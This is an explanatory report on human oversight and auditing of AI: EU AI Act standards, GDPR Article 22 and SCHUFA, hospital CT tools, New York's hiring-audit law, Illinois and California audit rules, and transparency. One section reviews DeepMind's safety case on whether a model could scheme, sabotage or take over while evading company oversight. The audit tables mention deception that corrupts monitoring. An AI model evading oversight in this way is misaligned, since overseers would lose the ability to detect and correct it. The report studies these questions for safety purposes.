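Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. It was originally going to be covered by EN 18229-1, which is also still a draft. VDE, a German engineering association, has described Part 1 under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the current version, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates to May, covers only logging. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, according to its own *AI trustworthiness framework*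 (2026).

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write these documents, have finished one standard for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a designer uses to run its development work, so it supports oversight only indirectly.

The table of contents of the committee's draft on oversight lists three kinds of measure: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It also lists clauses on testing for automation bias and on the limits of residual risk when a designer relies on measures that the deployer carries out. If the final text keeps the residual risk clause and makes it strict, a designer could no longer deal with a serious known weakness merely by mentioning it in the manual.

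The draft could change, but perhaps not as much as its critics want. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track in which a draft that gets a positive result at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, designers may spend its first years following clauses that reviewers have already criticised.

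The draft is also intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It describes what the maker should provide to a hospital, for example, but gives much less guidance on how many radiologists the hospital needs or how long their shifts should be. The Commission plans guidelines on the duties of both makers and deployers, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Like those draft guidelines, they would not be binding.

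### Does a human decide at all?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

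Article 22 therefore depends on whether a person made the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns how well a person can supervise the system. A company might escape Article 22 by adding a human decision-maker, but it could not escape the AI Act's high-risk rules this way. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement is required for high-risk systems but does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

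In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 harder to avoid with its ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

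The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The national court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA, which does know, would have had no duty to explain an automated decision.

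This approach is useful for thinking about divided oversight more generally, because the Court looked at who had actually shaped the result, regardless of the contract between the companies. The Court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A bank might respond by encouraging its loan officers to disagree with the score occasionally. The officers would look more independent, but their decisions would improve only if they disagreed in the right cases.

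A lender whose officers really reach their own conclusions may fall outside Article 22. From December 2027, the AI Act would still require the lender to train and support them, because it classes credit scoring as high-risk. In the hospital, Article 22 probably does not cover the radiologist's report, which she writes and signs. The order of her worklist is a harder case, because the tool changes it without anyone's approval and a long wait could seriously harm a patient.

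### What each side cannot see

The gap that the Court found in lending also exists between the makers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. A deployer can monitor and correct a system only as far as the designer has made that possible. If the CT tool has a fixed alert threshold, the hospital cannot lower it for elderly patients who have had a fall. Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for monitoring the tool, but if the tool does not record which scans it failed to process, the safety team cannot count them.

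Designers have the opposite difficulty, because they know the system but not the places where people use it. Suppose a hospital supplies 2 per cent of the scans the tool reads, and a new scanner there doubles the share of bleeds the tool misses from 5 to 10 per cent. If bleeds are equally common everywhere, the tool's overall miss rate rises from 5 to 5.1 per cent, which looks like chance. To identify the problem, the maker would have to analyse each hospital's results separately and know about the new scanner.

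Sometimes only the designer could see a pattern of failures across deployers. If 50 hospitals each have two unexplained misses a year with the same model of scanner, each may put its two cases down to bad luck. The combined 100 cases would be enough to raise the alarm, but only if the hospitals report them and describe the scanner in the same way. The Act requires designers to monitor their systems after sale, but the Omnibus dropped the plan for a compulsory common monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This lets each designer fit its monitoring to its product, but makes it more likely that hospitals will have to report to different designers in different ways.

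### Several firms in between

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that an AI system often involves more than one designer and one deployer. One firm may train a general-purpose model, another may adapt it, a third may host it, and a fourth may build it into the product that a bank or hospital buys. The result depends on all of them working together, but each can see only part of the chain. Cobbe and her co-authors call the limit of each firm's view the "accountability horizon". A bank may know which company sold it the product but not which one trained the model, and the company that trained the model may not know that a bank is using it to assess loans.

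The AI Act deals with this partly by letting the role of designer pass to another organisation. As Data Protection Report explains, an organisation can become a provider by putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A company whose HR department sets up a chatbot to sift CVs could therefore take on all of a designer's duties without having developed anything. It would have to make sure that people can oversee the chatbot, under Article 14, and assign its own staff to do so, under Article 26.

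Such a company would be badly placed to do the first of these. It did not train the model, cannot look inside it, and may not know how it treats applicants from different groups. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider, where relevant, to share technical documentation with the new one, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine providers that refuse.

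However, a large exception applies if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider then has no duty to give any of this help. A chatbot company could put this ban in its terms of use, and an HR department that ignored it would have the designer's duties without a right to the designer's help. The exception is understandable, since a company should not have to support a use it has forbidden, but it leaves the least help for the organisations most likely to misjudge what they are doing.

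A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. Publishers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The rule helps a medical device company that buys a model and has lawyers to negotiate the terms, but it probably does less for a small firm that accepts a large supplier's standard contract. The Commission also has direct powers over the companies that make general-purpose models, and these powers matter most where a customer has no bargaining power.

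Splitting a product into parts does not exempt it from the rules. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines treat linked AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and they apply the same principle to agents that coordinate their actions. Someone has to test the combination, because a fault may appear only when the parts work together, as when the blur warning was lost between the CT tool and the worklist.

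### Testing whether the duties have been met

Even with one designer and one deployer, it is hard to tell whether either has done enough. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but doesn't say what share of errors they should catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, place possible tests on a scale from simple checklists to experiments with overseers. The table also includes the test that Mitchell and colleagues propose, which uses planted errors.

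| Test | What it involves | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | An auditor confirms that training, warnings and a stop button exist | Low | Every item can be in place while overseers miss most errors |
| Experiment | Overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they catch | High; needs specialists in human behaviour | Results may not hold for other staff, workplaces or versions |
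| Comparison of designs | Researchers try out different explanations, training or working conditions | Higher still; often takes several studies | Shows which design is better, which may still not be good enough |
| Planted errors in normal work | The deployer adds known errors and removes them before they do harm | Moderate, but continuous | Staff may learn to spot the planted errors, or resent being watched |

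Small companies can afford a checklist, and auditors can apply it the same way everywhere. Langer, Lazar and Baum give examples of possible items, such as whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to trust AI too much. But she could still trust it too much after being told. Auditors could add items on her skills or the length of her shifts, but it isn't obvious when the list would be complete. Without concrete standards, a company can also describe almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

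Experiments measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but they need many cases. If a radiologist catches 14 of a tool's 20 errors, or 70 per cent, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. If she catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63 to 76 per cent. A tool that gets 20 scans in 1,000 wrong would have to read 10,000 scans to produce 200 errors, and experts would have to establish the right answer for each scan.

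Researchers can save time by testing a radiologist on a set of scans with many more errors than usual. But because people are worse at noticing rare errors, she may do better in the test than at work. Researchers also need to count the correct results she overrules.

Some duties are hard to test, whatever the budget, because nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. A later scan or operation can confirm a bleed, but no later check can confirm that a hiring decision was fair, because fairness has several definitions and a decision cannot always satisfy all of them. Testers of such systems have to choose a definition first, and their result will mean little to someone who prefers another.

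Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist's result is not clear enough. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would make more sense to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much harm a missed error could do, and to require one for the CT tool even if its paperwork is perfect.

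Two experiments could also show whether the maker or the hospital has fallen short. The maker could test the tool before sale with rested radiologists who have enough time. If they miss many of its errors, the fault probably lies in the design, which is the maker's responsibility under Article 14. If they do well but the hospital's radiologists do badly with the same tool on a night shift, the hospital should look at its staffing, training and workload, which are its responsibility under Article 26. The maker could supply the same test scans to every hospital, so that each would pay only for its radiologists' time.

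## What do auditors and regulators add, and who checks them?

An audit lets people outside a company find out whether its systems and overseers work as the company claims. A regulator can order the company to change them but usually knows less about them than the company does, so it relies on auditors, complaints and its own inspectors to learn what is wrong.

### From scope to follow-up

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial systems.

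The first step is to decide the *scope*, or what the auditor will examine. Local Law 144 covers race, ethnicity and sex, including combinations of them, but not age. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a tool that rejected every older applicant. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case about software that rejected older applicants in this way.

The *criteria* are the standard against which the auditor measures the tool. The main measure here is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio for women is 25 per cent divided by 30 per cent, or about 0.83. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum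 ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes stricter criteria, under which the auditor also examines how the company governs the tool and whether it has assessed the risk of bias.

The auditor then needs access to evidence. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice the auditor may have little choice, because most employers lease their tools, and typically neither the employer nor the auditor can see the vendor's training data or how the software works internally.

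The *tests* are calculations based on records of past use. These records can sometimes come from other employers that use the same tool, which may hide a local problem. Suppose a vendor's customers together select 30 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.9. One of them selects 60 of its 200 male applicants but 36 of its 200 female applicants, a ratio of 0.6. If that employer can rely on the pooled data, it will publish the 0.9. Both figures measure only what the tool recommends, so neither shows whether recruiters catch its mistakes.

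After an auditor gives an opinion, somebody has to act on it. Local Law 144 leaves this mostly to job applicants, who are supposed to read the results and avoid employers with biased tools. It doesn't require anyone to fix or withdraw a tool that does badly in an audit.

### Who the auditor depends on

In a *first-party* audit, a company's own staff do the work. They can see almost everything, but their employer also wants to release the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their assessments or approve a system early to meet a deadline. A *contracted* auditor comes from outside, but the company pays for the work and usually helps decide what the auditor sees. A *fully outside* auditor, such as an academic or a journalist, doesn't depend on the company for business, but often has to work from what it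 has published.

People use the term "third-party audit" for both contracted and fully outside audits, which obscures this difference. Government testers do not fit neatly into either category. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These institutes did not depend on the developers for income, but they needed the developers to give them access.

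### New York's missing audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after Local Law 144 took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent).

The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool's score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot easily check. The study calls this "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor,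 or is hiding a bad result.

An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that a person makes the decision. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, told Columbia News Service that many employers were doing so (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). The tool could fall outside the law even if a recruiter barely looks at the applications, which is when the experiments on human reviewers suggest an audit would be most useful.

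Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results had a strong reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. The published ratios therefore cannot show how the tools used across the city perform.

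Enforcement depended on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. More than a year after the law took effect, a department spokesperson told Columbia News Service that it had received none. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later found one possible reason. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

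The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, also repeated some of the department's work. The department had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. According to the Comptroller, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

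New York City employed people with relevant expertise, but the department did not consult them. Hiring more experts would not have solved that problem, which differs from the common objection that AI regulators depend on the companies they regulate for technical knowledge. The 17 potential problems concern how well companies complied with the law, so they don't show how many of the tools were biased.

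The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommended changes. It plans to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers recheck their bias audits under legal privilege. That is sensible advice for a client, but privilege would probably prevent the public from seeing any faults the lawyers found.

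### Six reviewers and a safety case

Outsiders can review a developer's safety case without a contract. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether the safety case Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro held up.

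The review team had six members, with experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance. Each member worked about one day a week for three months, and together they put in roughly four months of full-time work. They relied on published material, mainly the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and the model's documentation. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

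One step in DeepMind's argument was that people working under the company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. From this, DeepMind inferred that an AI system under comparable oversight would need exceptional skill at avoiding detection to cause such harm. The safety case cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this step, but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in it, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. They considered this an intuitive analogy rather than substantial evidence.

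They also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone needing to deceive an overseer. These were accidents at other companies, so they don't show how well DeepMind would stop a saboteur, but they do show that DeepMind needed evidence for such a general claim.

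The safety case also did not adequately describe how the oversight worked in practice. Barrett and colleagues doubted the comparison with employees because AI systems can work faster, produce more than people can review, and repeat the same error in many places at once. DeepMind itself had listed some related weaknesses in its argument.

Limited access made the review slower and its conclusions weaker. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. With closer contact, they could have returned the document early and asked for the missing information.

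The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision, and tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who want their own argument to succeed. Their findings show that the published argument did not establish that human oversight would work, but DeepMind may have had better evidence that it did not publish.

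### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues would not call the DeepMind review an audit, because their definition requires secure access to non-public information. They propose audits for companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditor would check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They also define four AI Assurance Levels to show how far outsiders can rely on the result.

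| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, with its safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Several systems, samples of logs, incident records and decisions; interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
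| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

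At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they cannot test. They could report that they found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, but they could not rule out that the company had concealed a more capable system. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. At level 4, they aim to rule out deliberate deception as well as honest error.

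The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a public chatbot might have good safeguards while staff use a version with fewer restrictions. A company might also relax a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies and to state what would make their conclusions out of date. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get a thorough review once or twice a year, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest. New releases and serious incidents would also trigger reviews.

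They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Some of them also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which would probably gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to want evidence that more expensive audits catch more problems, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. So far the levels are a design with no track record of catching more problems.

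### Who chooses, pays and dismisses

Illinois's new AI safety law, SB 315, broadly follows those of California and New York but is the only one to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies this duty to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They need an audit every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

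The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material breaches and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the state.

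Most of the criteria come from a safety framework that the developer writes. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but largely leaves the developer to decide how to handle them. If a developer wrote a weak framework and followed it, the auditor could truthfully report that it had complied. The law also doesn't specify an assurance level. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which are much better established for company accounts than for AI safety.

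The payment rules leave a familiar conflict of interest. The developer can't pay more for a favourable report, but the audit provisions don't stop it from hiring a different auditor the next year. Few companies are large enough to need such an audit, so losing one client could hurt an auditor badly. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. At level 3, they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor.

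Good evidence from pollution control shows that such rules matter. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described their two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The same reforms might work less well for AI, because measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging a company's safety practices. But the conflict of interest is the same, and it could be harder to spot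 when the result depends more on the auditor's judgement.

California has focused on the quality of auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026. The first, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". A designated organisation can accept market-rate fees from the companies it assesses if payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example because of conflicts of interest or misleading reports. However, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that the scheme is voluntary, so no company has to hire one of these organisations.

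The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to a CalMatters summary written before the governor signed the bill, the agency must set up the register by January 2029 and let people report misconduct there. From then on, anyone who sells or conducts the audits the bill covers must be registered. The two laws could make it easier to identify a bad auditor, but they don't require more companies to undergo audits.

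SB 813 also shows how a state can come to depend on the industry for expertise. The agency has to consult working groups whose members include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet. The safety experts can counter that interest if they have enough time and information to challenge the engineers. Excluding the companies would be risky too, because the agency might then write tests that don't fit the systems in use.

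On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

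Embedded evaluators could notice changes that an annual audit would miss, and could ask about a decision before the company carried it out. But because they would spend their days with its staff, they could come to see the company's problems as the company does. A company that is free to end the arrangement could also remove an evaluator when the findings became awkward. The pledges would be more convincing if an outside body chose and paid the evaluators, and if the evaluators could publish their reasons for leaving.

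Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on companies that supply general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough or it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate a model without the company's invitation, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

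The next table compares these arrangements. "Probably" marks points on which a voluntary promise leaves the company free unless it agrees otherwise.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who can dismiss the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | The employer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer |
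| California, SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit, from organisations the state has designated | The company | The company; the state can also withdraw the designation |
| White House accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably the company |
| European Commission | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | The Commission |

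Only the Commission can investigate without using an examiner the company has picked. But it may lack capacity, because models change quickly and AI companies also want to hire the staff and outside experts it needs to understand them. It can ask companies to explain their systems, but it needs someone who can tell whether the explanations are complete. Private auditors could help if they reported to the Commission instead of their clients.

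### Who audits the auditor?

Auditors seem to need auditors of their own, because nobody can simply take their word any more than a company's, and so on without end. In practice, each further check can be smaller than the one before. The New York Comptroller's staff learned a good deal about the department by rereading the material from 32 companies and making some telephone calls, without redoing every employer's bias audit. The Comptroller is an elected official with no obvious interest in making the department or the employers look good, and voters can judge the Comptroller's work.

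A body that supervises auditors could repeat a random sample of their work. Suppose it rechecks 10 per cent of audits and always recognises a false one. An auditor who falsifies ten reports a year would then have about a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This could work for hiring tools, where there may be hundreds of audits, but not for frontier AI, where a single false report might be the only one that mattered and would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. For frontier AI companies, the supervisor should probably examine every audit, but repeat only the parts on which the conclusion most depends.

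Brundage and colleagues propose such an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's agency will have a similar power over the organisations it designates. But its register of auditors will be useful only if people notice misconduct and report it to the right place, and New York's complaint system shows how easily that can fail.

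Requiring companies to change auditors regularly reduces the auditor's incentive to please a client, but a new auditor might need months to understand how a large AI company works, and level 3 depends on a lead auditor staying for several years. As a compromise, American rules for company accounts require the partner in charge to be replaced after five years but let the firm stay on. Another option is to use several auditors, and Brundage and colleagues would require separately selected teams at level 4. As with the layers around the hospital tool, this helps much less if every team uses the same tests or relies on the same records from the company.

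Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking. In Illinois the lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, which at least identifies a responsible person. Under SB 813, an audit that follows the bill's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not settle the case, so a good report does not make a company immune. But if auditors faced unlimited claims, they might refuse the riskiest clients or fill their reports with qualifications. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who work in good faith, provided they follow established good practice.

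None of these measures stops a company from quietly replacing an auditor who asks difficult questions. Publicly traded American companies must announce a change of financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements, and the outgoing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. Illinois could add the same rule to its AI law before the first audits in 2028. The rule would cost little and help the next auditor see where to look for problems.

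## What kind of transparency does each overseer need?

Auditors, radiologists and patients may all want an AI system to be more transparent, but they need to see different things. People use "transparency" to refer to at least five of these things.

An *explanation* gives the reasons for one output. When the hospital's CT tool highlights the region where it has detected bleeding, the radiologist can compare that region with what she sees while the scan is still open. This supports what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, the condition that an overseer knows what the system is doing and what could go wrong.

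A *record* shows what the system did. The CT tool's log might list the scans it processed, the alerts it raised and the results radiologists overruled. An AI agent's record might include the commands it ran, the files it changed and the reasoning it wrote. Someone can read a record as it grows, but it is most useful for reviewing many cases afterwards. It also supports epistemic access, and it may strengthen an overseer's intentions if she knows colleagues will read it.

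*Documentation* describes what a system is for, how well it did in tests and where it tends to fail, as the instructions for use required by the AI Act are supposed to do. A hospital needs it before buying a system and again when training staff. It supports overseers' epistemic access by preparing them for faults they have not yet seen.

*Access* lets an auditor examine the model and its data and question the people who work with it, before release or at intervals afterwards. The auditor learns enough to check other people's claims, but somebody else has to act on the findings.

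*Disclosure* gives the public information, such as error rates or a notice that a hospital uses AI. Patients, journalists and legislators can use this information at any time. They cannot operate the tool, so disclosure works mainly by giving the maker and the hospital a reason to take care, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

All five mostly give overseers knowledge, and none gives them causal power. Having to read a long log at four in the morning could reduce a radiologist's self-control.

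The next table starts from the roles that Gaube and colleagues describe for the CT tool and adds what each person would need to see. Patients are not overseers, but public information is meant partly for them.

| Who | What they have to decide | What they need to see | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whether to repair or retrain the model | Missed bleeds from every hospital, with the scanner and software version | Record |
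| Hospital safety team | Whether to restrict or suspend the tool | Alerts, overrides and unprocessed scans for each scanner; the tool's known limits | Record and documentation |
| Radiologist | Whether to accept this result, and which scan to read next | The highlighted region, and a warning if the tool could not analyse the scan; its weaknesses, learned before the shift | Explanation and documentation |
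| Outside auditor | Whether the maker's and hospital's claims are true | Results on scans the auditor has chosen; training data, logs and staff | Access |
| Regulator | Whether to approve, restrict or withdraw the tool | Audit findings and serious incidents from all hospitals | Documentation, and the records and access it can demand |
| Patient | Whether to ask for a second reading, or complain | That the hospital uses the tool, how often it misses bleeds, and whom to contact | Disclosure |

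### Why one kind cannot replace another

An explanation of the CT tool's output can help the radiologist reject a false alarm. It helps much less with a missed bleed, the most dangerous error, because the tool has no region to highlight. To find missed bleeds, the hospital needs a record of unflagged scans and a way to learn which of those patients turned out to be bleeding.

That record comes too late to help tonight's patient. Documentation is available in time, but if the maker wrote it before the hospital installed its new scanner, it describes how the tool worked under different conditions. An auditor could test the tool on the new scanner's images, but the contract may keep the findings confidential, so the radiologist may never hear of them. A published error rate would be available to everyone, but an average over hundreds of hospitals could hide the tool's failure at one of them.

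*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, warns that most methods of explanation, including heat maps and written rationales, make a system seem more interpretable than it is. It recommends also telling clinicians what the system is for, what its limits are, how uncertain it is and what evidence supports it, so that they can decide whether to trust, verify or reject a result.

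### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Recent experiments suggest that explanations often make people accept more advice, whether or not the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined a car's photographs with its technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Some people in each group received a written explanation as well.

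The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not its two separate conclusions agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct. People who saw the two conclusions agree still followed the advice more often, and people who saw them conflict decided much as they would have anyway. The written explanations made decisions more accurate, but only because people accepted more of the advice, and people were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

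Explanations can raise people's accuracy without making them better at spotting an AI's errors. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. A person who accepts 60 per cent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, will accept 45 correct answers and reverse 10 wrong ones, for a total of 55 correct. If explanations persuade her to accept 80 per cent, she will accept 60 correct answers and reverse 5 wrong ones, for a total of 65. Her accuracy rises by ten points, but she catches half as many errors. An employer measuring accuracy would be pleased with the explanations, even though they made her a worse overseer.

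*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the CT tool. In it, 101 American radiologists assessed 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

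Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than radiologists who saw little more than a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice only weakly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time. For those who saw little more than a diagnosis, the rate was 25.0 per cent if the accompanying text was correct and 30.6 per cent if it was not.

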